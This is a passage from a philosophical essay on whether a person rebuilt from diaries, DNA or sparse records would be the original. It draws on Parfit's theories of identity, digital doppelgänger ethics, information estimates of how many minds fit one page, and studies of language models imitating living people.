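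That last step needs more support than he gives it. The gradual case is persuasive because old and new parts work side by side and Dave can stay conscious throughout. Neither is true of Anna. A coma patient still has a brain, but for more than a century nothing remained of the original Anna except paper and a lock of hair. An optimist could say that the records preserved the information until someone could use it, as a coma patient's brain does. This position is coherent, but the argument from gradual replacement doesn't establish it.

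Jonah Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks that argument fails even for Dave. Goldwater compares instant uploading to faxing, in which one machine sends instructions and another prints a second sheet while the original stays where it was. He compares gradual uploading to repairing one sheet bit by bit, which sends nothing. So even if Dave survives the repairs, we learn nothing about whether he could survive being faxed. Goldwater credits Massimo Pigliucci (2014), in *Mind uploading*, with a similar criticism of Chalmers.

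The contrast between gradual replacement and copying is less sharp than Goldwater makes it. In one version of the gradual case, each replacement part is a process in a distant computer that communicates with the rest of the brain by radio. By the end, all of Dave's thinking happens in the computer, though nobody ever sent a finished copy there. But this doesn't show that Anna is the same person as the original, because she never shared any working parts with the original and is as clear a case of a copy as any.

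Goldwater allows that optimists could be right if minds are like novels. A novel is an abstract object that can exist in many copies at once, so a novelist who wants her book to survive needn't care which copy does, whereas a painting is one particular thing, and a painter would not be satisfied with a good reproduction. On this view, Anna could be the original, but so could the Anna in the other museum. Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are like this, but he points out that the leading theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, treat a person as a particular thing. If the novel comparison is right, the case for a second Anna would also be weaker than the case for the first, because bringing a lost book back into print is worth doing, but printing another copy when the shops are full achieves much less.

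### Whether diaries and DNA are the right kind of cause

Parfit's best-known case, Teletransportation, is close to destructive uploading. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) describes a scanner that destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars that builds a replica out of new matter. He says some readers of science fiction think this is a way of travelling, and others think it is a way of dying.

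Professional philosophers are split too. In a 2009 survey of 931 of them, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive teletransportation, and 31% towards the view that they die. Those who held a psychological theory of identity favoured survival by 67% to 22%, and those who held a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%. The survey included no questions about uploading or about rebuilding a person from records such as diaries.

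Psychological theories differ over what has to connect the earlier mind to the later one. Parfit (1993), in *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, gives three conditions for someone today to be the same person as someone in the past. She must be psychologically continuous with that person, the continuity must have the right kind of cause, and no different person may also be continuous with them. (He reworded the last condition because it already uses the idea of a different person, which made the definition look circular.)

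Anna's case depends on the second condition, and Parfit distinguishes three versions of it. The narrow version requires the normal cause, the wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest version accepts any cause.

On the narrow version, Anna is not the original, because the normal cause of remembering a burn is having a brain that was there at the time and has lasted ever since. The replica on Mars also fails this test.

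On the wide version, whether Anna is the same person as the original depends on how well the method works in general. If the records are enough that the engineers could do the same for anyone who left as much behind, she is the same person. If their method usually produces strangers and they got lucky with Anna, she isn't. But it is odd for her identity to depend on how the engineers would have done with other people's diaries. A patient cured by an unreliable drug is as healthy as one cured by a reliable drug. This is a reason to prefer the widest version, on which Anna is the same person either way. Even the widest version requires some causal link to the original, so a chance match doesn't qualify.

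The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. The woman felt the burn, remembered it and wrote it down, and the engineers gave Anna the memory from her diary, so Anna's memory came from the original's own. Anna's quick temper may be different. If the engineers inferred it from the DNA in a lock of hair, it didn't come from the original's temper. Both tempers came from the same genes, as identical twins' tempers may, and twins don't continue each other. A memory that the engineers recovered from a neighbour's account of the accident has a similar problem. So even an Anna who resembled the original perfectly might be continuous with her only where the original's own thoughts and feelings produced the evidence.

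Someone might object that the widest version makes survival too easy. A hypnotist could use the same diaries to replace all of an actress's memories with the dead woman's, and many people would say he had destroyed the actress without bringing anybody back. Defenders of the widest version have to say that he destroyed the actress and brought the dead woman back. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit says he thinks such cases show what people believe about identity, but not which of those beliefs are true.

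### Whether identity is what matters

Parfit thinks people care too much about whether a replica would be the same person. He claims that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is someone else. His main argument is fission. Suppose surgeons could transplant either half of his brain into a new body, and he would survive if only one of the transplants worked. If both work, there are two people with equal claims to be him, and he can't be both. It would be strange to regard the second success as fatal. Psychological continuity with some future person is therefore what he has reason to want. He calls this Relation R, and he thinks any cause of it is good enough.

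If he is right, the second museum does no harm. Perhaps neither Anna is strictly the original, but each gives the original most of what she could have wanted from survival.

*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, by Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024), sets Parfit's view against two cases from Jeff McMahan. In one, a soldier faces a mission that will certainly kill whoever goes. His superiors let him have a replica made first and choose which of the two to send, and McMahan expects most people to send the replica. In the other, a missile is about to hit the Pentagon, and an employee has just enough time to send a scan of himself to Alaska, where a machine will build his replica. McMahan thinks most people in this case would rather leave a replica than nothing. He concludes that rational concern for one's own future depends on the physical continuity of the brain. Iglesias and colleagues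 suggest instead that such concern comes in degrees, so a replica might deserve some of it but less than one's own future self.

The woman in 1890 was in much the same position as the man at the Pentagon. She was going to die whatever anyone did, and the only alternative to Anna was nothing. If he wants a replica out of rational self-concern, she too had some reason to want Anna, and no comparable reason to want Berta. But he may want one because his children will need a father, or because he would like somebody to finish his work. Those would be good reasons to send the scan even if the man in Alaska were only a capable stranger with the right memories.

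Parfit's claim can also be used to argue against choosing Anna over Berta. If a replica is about as good as ordinary survival, that may be because replicas have something precious, or because ordinary survival is worth less than people suppose. In the second case, continuing the original's life isn't so different from starting a new one, so there is less reason to choose Anna.

### How the theories bear on the choice

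Biological theories hold that a person survives only if their brain or living body does. The physical criterion, explained in LSE's *Ph103* lecture notes, similarly requires enough of the person's physical make-up to continue, and its supporters deny that a person survives teletransportation. At the other extreme, some Buddhist philosophers, and David Hume in the eighteenth century, denied that there is any lasting self. They saw a person's life as a series of connected experiences with no enduring owner.

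| Theory | Is Anna the original? | What follows for preferring her to Berta |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | No. The brain and body are gone. | Identity gives no reason. Any reason must come from elsewhere, such as the wishes of living relatives. |
| Psychological, with a required cause | No if the cause must be normal. Yes if it need only be reliable and the method is. | If yes, making Anna gives a dead woman more life, and making Berta does that for nobody. If no, identity gives no reason. |
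| Psychological, with any cause | Yes, if the original's own mind is the source of enough of hers and there is no second Anna. | The same reason, even if the method seldom works. |
| Closest continuer | Yes, if she is close enough and nobody else is as close. | The same reason, but a rival could remove it. |
| No lasting self | No, though by the same standard the woman of 1890 was not the girl who burned her hand. | None from identity. There may be a weaker reason if connections between experiences matter in themselves. |

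A "yes" in the middle column has no moral importance in itself on the impersonal total view. It can matter on a person-affecting view, but only if something can still be good for a person after she has died.

Uncertainty about the theories doesn't remove the reason altogether. None of the five gives Berta an advantage, so someone who sees even a one-in-ten chance that Anna is the original could treat that chance as a tiebreaker when the two lives would be equally good. But other considerations could easily outweigh it, and one in ten may be too high on the biological view.

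### Houses, husbands and poisoned lodgers

Some things could pass to Anna automatically only if she is the original. The woman owned a house, which she left to her daughter, and a great-grandson now lives in it. If Anna is the original, she can argue that her will took effect too soon. He still might not have to move out, since people who turn up after a court has declared them dead don't always recover everything they owned. If Anna is somebody new, she has no claim unless the will provided for a person rebuilt from the diaries. Two Annas would also have to work out how to share the house, and Chalmers admits that treating uploading as fission raises uncomfortable questions of this kind.

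Marriage is a harder case. Suppose the engineers rebuild the husband too. If both people are the originals, and death only interrupted their marriage, they may still be married. If neither is, they are strangers who remember the same wedding, and they would be married only if they both chose to be.

The original also promised a friend never to publish her letters. If Anna is the original, she made that promise and must keep it. If she isn't, she may still have good reasons to keep the secret, as an executor would, but publishing the letters wouldn't break a promise of her own.

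Being the original person could be a disadvantage if that person did something wrong. Suppose the diaries reveal that the woman poisoned a lodger. If Anna is that woman, she did it and has never answered for it. If she is someone new, she is innocent, even though she remembers doing it. She may still have the original's character, which would be a reason to watch her but not to punish her. Berta may also remember poisoning a lodger, but her lodger never existed, so she has nothing to answer for. Even if Anna is guilty, her toothache matters as much as Berta's.

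### If other people decide who she is

Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that personal identity is in large part a social construct that depends on rules people make, much as property and marriage do. They separate the first-person question, whether I will still exist, from the third-person question, whether others should give the synthetic person the original person's roles, rights and duties. They think the second is rather like the question of who is Prime Minister, since nobody, however talented, can hold that office without a society that recognises it.

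Bamford and Danaher's main example is the Dalai Lama. Tibetan Buddhists recognised the fourteenth, born in 1935, as the reincarnation of the thirteenth when he was two. The accepted tests include whether the child can identify his predecessor's possessions and the people who were close to him. The predecessor's disciples then bring the child up in the role, so he grows into the identity they expect. Bamford and Danaher don't share the belief in reincarnation, but they use the case to show that a society can already accept and sustain a transfer of identity between two bodies.

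On this account, a long gap counts against Anna even if she matches the original perfectly. Bamford and Danaher point out that after a death the person's relationships break down and society moves on, which makes it harder for the person to fit back in. Nobody alive in Anna's time knew the original. If a man died last spring and his wife and colleagues welcomed a less accurate copy of him home, that copy might have a better claim to be him than Anna has to be her original.

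The two authors disagree about how far to take this. One holds that there is no objective truth about which identity belongs to which human, only what people believe. The other thinks social conditions matter a great deal but may not be the only thing that matters.

The second position is easier to defend. A community can decide who gets the house, but it doesn't seem able to decide whose hand was on the stove. In the 1550s Arnaud du Tilh arrived in the French village of Artigat claiming to be Martin Guerre, who had disappeared some years before. He lived with Guerre's wife for about three years, and many villagers accepted him, until a dispute led to a trial and the real Guerre appeared. The villagers concluded that they had been wrong about who du Tilh was, not that he had been Guerre until they changed their minds. If Berta tricked Anna's descendants into accepting her, they could likewise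 discover that they had been wrong about who she was.

### Digital doppelgängers

Cruder reconstructions already exist. "Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges" (Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025), an editorial, mentions Sun Kai, who talks every day to an AI avatar of his dead mother. In the same February 2025 issue of the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Iglesias, Earp and their co-authors asked whether digital doppelgängers could give people some of what they want from a longer life. They use the term for a program that mimics a particular person's style, memories and judgements, such as a language model further trained on everything she wrote.

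Iglesias and colleagues assume that doppelgängers, programs that imitate a particular person, feel nothing, and they take no position on whether one could be that person. They separate three reasons for wanting to live longer: to go on having experiences, to leave a legacy, and to look after particular people and relationships. They think a doppelgänger probably can't help with the first but could partly serve the other two. In their example, a novelist with Alzheimer's disease has written 80% of her last book. She trains a model on her work, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her husband to run it after she dies. If she would have approved of the result, they say, then in a sense she finished the novel.

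They call this connection Relation D, which is like Relation R except that the doppelgänger has no experiences. They tentatively rank continuity of a working brain first among the reasons for self-interested concern, followed by Relation R and then Relation D. All three come in degrees, so a strong link of a lower-ranked kind may matter more than a weak link of a higher-ranked one. The novelist might reasonably spend her last clear months training the model instead of rushing the book, because her future self may be less able to finish it.

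Replies in the same issue challenge different parts of this argument. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers: They Will Matter When Conscious*, argues that whether doppelgängers matter depends on whether they are conscious. *The Authenticity Requirement* (2025) argues that using digital twins to secure these goods can be self-defeating, and *Who Achieves What* (2025) asks whose achievement the finished project would be. D'Alessandro, Ford and Yankoski, in *I Contain Multitudes*, propose different kinds of doppelgänger for different aims. Häyry and Sukenick (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers Cannot Be Ethically Created*, reject the whole project.

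A later paper, *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (2026), objects to calling these systems twins. To count as a twin, a system might have to behave like the person, represent her mind, or share her experience, and the paper argues that current systems do none of these. It warns that grieving families may become attached to an illusion.

Anna would meet all three conditions, because she is by assumption conscious and a perfect match. But her consciousness complicates the use that Iglesias and colleagues have in mind. If the woman who died in 1890 left a novel unfinished, a doppelgänger could complete it without anyone having to ask whether it wanted to. Anna might be tired of the book. She can abandon it if she is the original, as any author can, and if she is somebody new, she has no obligation to fulfil another woman's ambition, even though her makers gave it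 to her.

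## A grandfather known from one page of text

Anna's makers would need something like a lifetime of detailed diaries to reproduce the original exactly. Most dead people left far less, perhaps a few letters or a name in a parish register. With records that thin, engineers could build somebody who fits all the evidence but is still quite unlike the person who died.

In November 2015, the LessWrong users crmflynn and Jacob Cannell argued in the comments on a post about whether this would matter. In the post, *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, crmflynn imagined simulated worlds whose inhabitants go on to a pleasant afterlife when they die. These inhabitants were entirely new people, and crmflynn doubted that anyone could replicate the dead. But Cannell, who had proposed resurrection by simulation in 2012, thought people would want their dead relatives back.

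### The grandfather and Olga

Cannell's grandfather died in the 1950s. He left a few photographs, some letters and some poetry, and Cannell thought the grandfather's DNA was recoverable. Cannell admitted that this was little information, but he thought having so little made the job easier. In his view, personal identity is relative to what people know, so a simulated man who fits everything the family knows about the grandfather is good enough to be the grandfather. Only the opinions of people who knew the grandfather count, and they can test the simulated man only against what they remember.

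The other user, gjm, drew the opposite conclusion, that if so little survives, engineers could at best make a man who somewhat resembled the grandfather. gjm imagined meeting a simulation of his own grandfather, built from equally thin records, and said that failing to prove the man was an impostor would be very different from having good reason to think he was genuine.

gjm then supposed that somebody offered to simulate his great-great-great-great-great-aunt Olga, about whom he knew nothing at all. He could not tell how closely the simulation resembled the real Olga, so it would have little extra value for him compared with a random person. The new Olga would get no more out of life for being modelled on an ancestor. As for the old one, gjm asked himself how pleased he would be to learn that someone in 200 years would make a simulation with his name and a slightly similar personality. He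 couldn't care less.

Cannell replied that resurrection would begin with people whose preserved brains had some damage, which an AI would repair by inference, rather than with distant ancestors. Those people would want their parents back, their parents would want their own parents back, and so on. The practice might plausibly spread this way, but the records get thinner at each step, and Olga is only about six generations back.

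The grandfather is a close relative with a thin record, while Olga is a remote one with no record. We can separate kinship from evidence by imagining a grandfather who left nothing. Cannell's standard would then be very easy to meet, since any man of about the right age would fit everything the family knew. A family could even make their grandfather easier to revive by burning his letters. That can't be right, so the standard must be whether the simulated man resembles the grandfather, not whether he matches the surviving records.

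Cannell did accept that some versions of a person are objectively more authentic than others, though he thought this mattered much less than consistency with recorded history. He compared the versions to different biographies of the same person. But a biographer can leave a gap where the evidence runs out. A simulated grandfather can't be missing his childhood, so he has to be more like a historical novel that agrees with every surviving document and makes up the rest.

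Cannell also asked gjm to imagine dying in an accident and waking up as a simulation in 2046, with the same memories and with friends who still used his name. Cannell asked whether he would really tell them to turn him off because he wasn't the same person. gjm said he would be happy to keep running, but would ask why they thought he was an accurate model, since he couldn't check this from his own memories. This seems a good answer, because Berta would not want to be turned off either, and her wish to keep running doesn't make her a real woman who died.

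### How many people fit one page

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each useful bit halves the number of candidates. If it takes N bits to specify how one person differs from other people, and the surviving records supply E of them, then about 2^(N−E) possible people fit the records.

In the discussion under *Newcomb, Bostrom, Calvin*, gjm used a gigabyte as an illustrative value for N, which is 8 × 10^9 bits. English text carries only about one bit per character, according to Anders Sandberg's *How many persons can there be* (2012), a blog post on whether anyone could rebuild a person from emails, recordings and DNA. The figure is low because readers can usually guess much of what comes next. A page of 3,000 characters therefore supplies about 3,000 bits, and fewer about the grandfather himself if half of it is about the weather. The number of candidates is:

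2^(8,000,000,000 − 3,000) = 2^7,999,997,000

The number of candidates that fit the page has about 2.4 billion digits. Only about one candidate in 10^903 fits, so the page rules out almost all of them, but that shortens the number by only 903 digits.

If the engineers built a million different grandfathers, all consistent with the page, in the hope that one of them was right, they would make up for only about 20 missing bits, because a million is about 2^20. Another 20 characters of his writing would have supplied as much. The plan could work if the records lacked only those 20 bits, but this grandfather's records lack nearly eight billion.

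Better computers don't supply the missing details either. gjm guessed that recovering a dead person might take a thousand times the resources of simulating a new one, and Cannell replied that most of the extra would go to historical research, which an AI could spread over billions of revivals. Perhaps it could, but that wouldn't add anything to the one page about this man. A superintelligence could work out everything the page implies and still have no idea whether he was afraid of his brother.

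gjm also suggested that the best evidence might lie in people's dealings with each other, so that engineers would have to fit whole communities together at once. This would recover something, because a neighbour's letter might mention the grandfather. But if 500 villagers left 10,000 pages between them, that is still only 20 pages each, however well the engineers cross-reference them.

One page isn't enough to rebuild the grandfather's mind, even though it takes little information to identify him. About 37 bits would pick out one person from a hundred billion, and a name, a village and a date of birth will often do it. But identifying someone this way requires a list to look them up in, and nobody has a list of complete minds. The grandfather's gravestone can identify the man the family is missing without showing what he was like.

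### What would make the problem smaller

N already excludes the general human structure that Chalmers expected to narrow the possibilities. Cannell stressed that brains are also full of redundancy. He estimated that a whole human mind contains between 10^10 and 10^14 bits of information, and thought the differences between people would take less. The lower figure comes from imagining a compressed record of a century of one person's inner monologue. A gigabyte is slightly below that figure.

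Even if that is far too high and ten megabytes would do, the number of candidates who fit the page would still have about 24 million digits. One page would be enough only if everything that distinguished the grandfather from other people could fit on it.

The grandfather's DNA would help more than a letter. Sandberg estimates that it takes about 20 megabytes to specify how one person's genome differs from a standard human one. That is 160 million bits, more than in 50,000 pages of text, but only 2% of a gigabyte, and many of those bits affect traits like his blood group or the shape of his ears. Genes also don't specify most of the brain's wiring, since there are far fewer genes than connections between neurons.

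People also repeat themselves. Someone may draft a long reply to an old letter, then discover that he sent almost the same reply years ago. This suggests that minds are simpler than people like to think, which would make N smaller. But it also reduces E, because the second reply adds almost nothing to the first. Sandberg makes the same point about verbal tics, which are informative only the first time an observer notices them.

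Finally, the engineers can tolerate small errors. The grandfather would still have been the same man if he had forgotten one bus journey. If any of 2^T candidates would be close enough, the engineers need only N − T bits. The saving depends on how large T is relative to N, and Sandberg works out an example.

### Sandberg's estimate

Sandberg assumes the engineers have unlimited computing power and asks only whether they would have enough information. Describing personality in the narrow sense would take little information. Psychologists often describe it by five traits, and measuring each to the nearest 1% gives 10^10 combinations, or about 33 bits. But two people with identical scores can speak different languages and remember different lives, so he counts possible brains instead.

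He takes a brain to have 10^11 neurons and about 10^15 connections. There are roughly 10^(7 × 10^15) ways to arrange the connections, so picking out one arrangement takes about 23 petabits (2.3 × 10^16 bits). He then supposes that any brain with 90% of the same connections would be the same person. He calls this optimistic, because losing the wrong connections can change someone a great deal. On this assumption, each person corresponds to about 10^(9.5 × 10^14) different brains. Dividing the number of arrangements by this figure leaves about 10^(6 × 10^15) distinguishable people. Picking out one of them takes about 20 petabits, so even this very generous allowance for error removes only about a seventh of the bits.

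Sandberg calculates that someone who revealed 10 kilobits of useful information every second, by moving or not moving, would need 63,377 years to reveal 20 petabits. At a megabit a second, it would take 633 years. He concludes that reconstruction from outside evidence looks infeasible, and that people without unlimited computing power will probably have to preserve the brain itself.

Twenty petabits is probably much too high. The calculation includes every way of connecting the neurons, almost all of which couldn't keep a body breathing. It also counts brains with different wiring as different people, even though some might have the same memories and character. If the true figure were a gigabyte, 10 kilobits a second would supply it in about nine days.

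Ordinary records fall well short of 10 kilobits a second, though. Speech carries only a few bits a second, so at three bits a second a person would have to talk without stopping for about 85 years to reveal a gigabyte of information. In the discussion under *If we’re relying on a future superintelligence to reconstruct our brains*, one suggestion is to wear a camera for decades and leave the hard disks in a vault, which would be cheaper than storing a frozen brain. One objection is that a brain has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths, far more than the number of bits recorded in a lifetime. How serious this is depends on how many of those strengths affect who somebody is, which nobody knows. Decades of video might therefore be enough to reconstruct a person, but one page of text is not, whether N is a gigabyte or 20 petabits.

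### How closely models match living people

Nobody can rebuild a brain from records, but researchers can make language models imitate particular living people and then ask those people whether the models' answers are right.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave the language model GPT-3 further training on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about three million tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers from the model to each question without selecting the good ones. Then 425 people tried to pick out Dennett's answer from the five. The 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. According to *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023), people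 with no background in philosophy did little better than guess.

This was impressive for 2023. The experiment tested whether the model could sound like Dennett on his own subjects. It was not an attempt to make a sentient machine philosopher, as Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* points out. Three million tokens come to about 4,000 pages, but that much writing on consciousness and evolution may contain very little about how he treated his friends. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* looks forward to systems that answer questions famous philosophers never considered. Dennett died in 2024, so nobody can now check a new answer against his.

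In a larger study of ordinary people, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words, or about 13 pages. Participants also answered surveys and played economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model each person's material, without the answers to the test questions, and asked it to answer as that person.

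Early results from this project looked very good. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports, models with an interview scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and opinions, and models with surveys as well scored 0.86. But these scores are fractions of how often people agreed with their own earlier answers, and a model that knew only someone's demographic details scored 0.74. The current version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and gives the plain percentages:

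| Basis for the answer | Agreement with the person's answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these models closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's consistency in repeating their own answers. A smaller model with extra training on other participants' answers reached 75.2%. Results for personality traits were also good. But the interviews and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games, which involved choices such as whether to share money with a stranger. The average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 for people repeating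 their own choices.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes 19 preregistered studies, covering 164 outcomes, that tested models built from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between the models' answers and those of the people they were based on was 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The personalised models were only modestly more accurate than the same language model without personal information.

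The figure for Twin-2K-500, a dataset that also has over 500 answers per person, sounds far better. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's baseline models reach 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of the rate at which people give the same answers when asked again, but reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

The two results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If most people like dogs, a model that predicts everyone likes dogs will usually be right, but it can't identify the people who don't. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested models on personality questionnaires and found that many stayed close to the population average or to their own defaults. It concludes that a low average error is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception,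 but only for some traits.

Collecting more answers may not fix this. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is working out which of a person's earlier answers bear on a new question, and how. Researchers may well get better at that, and future engineers would presumably be better still, but they could recover only what the records contain.

All this makes Berta look less different from Anna. The most common answer matched a given American's own answer 59.3% of the time, without using any information about that person. Berta, as a plausible woman of 1890, would presumably agree with Anna's original about many things, such as whether to boil the milk. Any claim that Anna resembles her original has to rest on what she gets right beyond what any plausible woman of 1890 would.

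### Different minds behind the same answers

A model that matched the grandfather on every question anyone could ask might still have no mind. In a 1981 thought experiment quoted in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that would talk like a person by looking up stored answers. Its programmers had given it a sensible answer to every possible question.

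Park and colleagues also trained decision trees, which are roughly sets of if-then rules, on other participants' survey answers. Given a new participant's demographic details and other survey answers, the trees predicted a missing answer correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the language model. Nobody would say the trees had anything like the participant's mind.

We assume Anna is conscious, so the worry in her case is that she may have somebody else's mind. Suppose the original woman wrote to her sister every Christmas that she longed to see her. She might have meant it, or she might have been relieved that bad trains kept them apart. The letters would be the same either way, so the engineers have to choose which woman to build. If they choose wrongly, the great-grandson will never find out, because he too has only the letters.

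The engineers could do a limited check by hiding ten of Anna's letters, building her from the rest, and seeing whether the simulation would have written the ten. Success would be some evidence that they had got her right, at least as a letter writer. But they can't do this with a single page, because hiding it would leave them nothing to build from.

### From reconstructed to invented

A grandfather whom engineers build from one page is almost entirely invented. Here is how much various records would supply if every bit were relevant and N were a gigabyte:

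| Record | Bits, at most | Share of a gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as with Olga | 0 | 0% |
| One page | 3,000 | 0.00004% |
| An interview of 6,491 words | 39,000 | 0.0005% |
| The text used for the Dennett model | 12 million | 0.15% |
| A page a day for 80 years | 88 million | 1.1% |
| DNA | 160 million | 2% |

Someone who left DNA and a page a day for 80 years would have supplied about 3%. So reconstructed and invented minds lie on a scale from Berta to a perfect copy, and nearly everyone who has died would be close to Berta's end. Berta herself might be slightly above zero if one of her makers gave her his own grandmother's laugh.

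This is awkward for anyone who thinks reconstructed minds have higher moral standing, because they would have to accept that Anna's toothache would matter slightly more if her makers had found another letter before they built her.

The shares may understate how much of a person survives, because some bits matter more than others. If the page records that the grandfather gave up drinking for his daughter's sake, that may matter more to the family than a megabyte about his commute. A well-chosen page would score higher on a measure that gave extra weight to what was central to him. But a page has room for only a few such facts, so it would still leave out most of his life.

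### How much fidelity a preference needs

People who prefer Anna to Berta because Anna is reconstructed have to decide how their preference depends on fidelity, meaning how much of the original she preserves. The preference might grow steadily with fidelity or apply only above some threshold.

Suppose someone thinks that making a perfect copy of the original instead of Berta is worth giving up the ten extra happy years Berta would have had. If the preference is proportional to the shares in the table, an Anna built from DNA and a page a day is worth nearly four months of that time, and a grandfather built from one page is worth about two minutes. If the preference instead applies fully above a threshold share and not at all below it, neither is worth anything with a threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 2%, that Anna is worth the full ten years and the grandfather is still worth nothing.

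It makes sense for a preference for a rebuilt mind to grow with the amount of recorded detail if the reasons for it come in degrees. A museum may be glad to restore half of a damaged fresco, and a great-grandson may enjoy talking to someone who gets a few of the family stories right. His preference might rise quickly and then level off if the first few facts matter most to him. But if he only wants a woman who looks like the photograph and can tell the story about the flood, an invented woman with the right face could learn the story and satisfy him too.

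A threshold fits the view, held by most theories of personal identity, that Anna either is the original or isn't. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be, and wherever it is, one more letter could turn no reason to choose her into a very strong one. A defender could reply that the boundary is vague, like the boundary of baldness. That would avoid the sudden jump, but it wouldn't help the grandfather, because one page of text falls far short of the boundary.

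Cannell's position combines the two awkwardly. He says that identity comes in "infinite shades of grey", which suggests a preference that grows with the amount of evidence, so a man known from one page would get very little of it. But he also treats agreement with the surviving evidence as good enough, and that threshold gets lower as the evidence disappears. For Olga, it is so low that any woman would pass, and whoever the engineers made under her name would be an invented person.

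## Minds generated at random in a very large universe

Engineers who build a grandfather from one page have to guess nearly everything about him. Paul Almond, an independent AI researcher in the UK, described a way to make such guesses at random. In his 2006 thought experiment, which Turchin quotes, a technician has lost the file containing a scan of somebody's brain. He writes a program that fills an empty file with ones and zeros, each determined by a quantum event that could go either way.

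The proposal relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. If the lost file were three bits long and read 101, generating three random bits would give eight branches of equal weight, and the new file would read 101 in one of them. A brain scan is vastly longer, but by the same reasoning, there is some branch in which the technician has restored the file exactly and can run it.

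The patient's wife will almost certainly gain nothing from this method. Even with three bits, she gets the wrong file in seven branches out of eight, and with a real scan nearly every version of her gets meaningless code. Turchin and Chernyakov say the method offers immortality-for-self, because the patient is alive somewhere from his own point of view. Immortality-for-others requires only a mind that meets the expectations of the people who miss him, which is what Cannell wanted for his grandfather. Turchin and Chernyakov think either would be much simpler than full resurrection.

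### Measure

A person's measure is the share of branches in which he exists or, on another definition, the share of all observers who are like him. The technician's program leaves the patient with almost no measure. Turchin supposes that a simulated mind takes up 10^15 bytes, and puts the chance of generating the right one at random at 1 in 2^(10^15). Since a byte is eight bits, the figure should be 1 in 2^(8 × 10^15). The error doesn't affect his argument, because even the chance he gives, which is the larger of the two, is 1 in a number with about 300 trillion digits.

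It is unclear whether such a tiny measure benefits the patient. Turchin reports that many authors would treat such a large decline in measure as death. Supporters of many worlds disagree in a similar way about quantum suicide, a thought experiment in which a quantum event decides whether someone dies. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, some of them, such as Max Tegmark, think that person should always expect to survive, because she can only find herself in a branch where she is alive. Others, including Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace, think her situation is like that of someone in a single universe governed by chance. If they are right, the patient should expect as little from the program as he would if there were only one branch.

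Turchin also worries about minds that almost match the patient's. For any file of n bits, there are n others that differ from it by one bit, and far more that differ by two or three. So for every branch that contains the patient, a great many contain a slightly altered version of him. One wrong bit would probably do no harm, but a few billion might leave him confused or in pain.

### Smith and Simpson

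Turchin simplifies the problem by supposing that only a person's name matters. Bob wants his dead friend back but remembers only that he was called John S. If a quantum generator picks every character of the name, Bob almost certainly gets gibberish, and John Smith appears in fewer than one branch in 10^30.

Turchin first repairs the method by starting from a general model of the human mind, so that any random settings produce a person. In the example, the generator now picks from real names. Bob gets Maria Stuart, and Smith's share rises to about one in 10^10. The second repair uses everything Bob knows and leaves only the rest to chance. Bob recalls that John was either Smith or Simpson, so he needs only one toss of a quantum coin. He is sure to get somebody who fits his memories, but Smith comes back in only half of the branches.

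The third repair brings in other universes. Suppose a second universe is exactly like Bob's, except that the friend who died there was John Simpson. The Bob in that universe has the same memories and tosses the same kind of coin.

| Universe | Friend who died | Measure of Smith created | Measure of Simpson created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's | John Smith | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The other Bob's | John Simpson | 0.5 | 0.5 |
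| Both together | One of each | 1 | 1 |

Each friend has the same measure of 1 afterwards as he had before he died. If Bob's coin gives him Simpson, he can look after Simpson knowing that a Bob elsewhere is looking after Smith.

Turchin and Chernyakov call this an acausal deal because the two Bobs can't communicate. Each Bob knows that the other reasons just as he does, so he can take his own decision to toss the coin as evidence that the other will toss his. If gigabytes were missing instead of half a surname, the deal would need something like 10^(10^9) generators, but each Bob would still have to run only one. A less exact copy of Bob might not run his generator and rely on the others to run theirs. Turchin suggests that participants with more resources could make extra minds to compensate.

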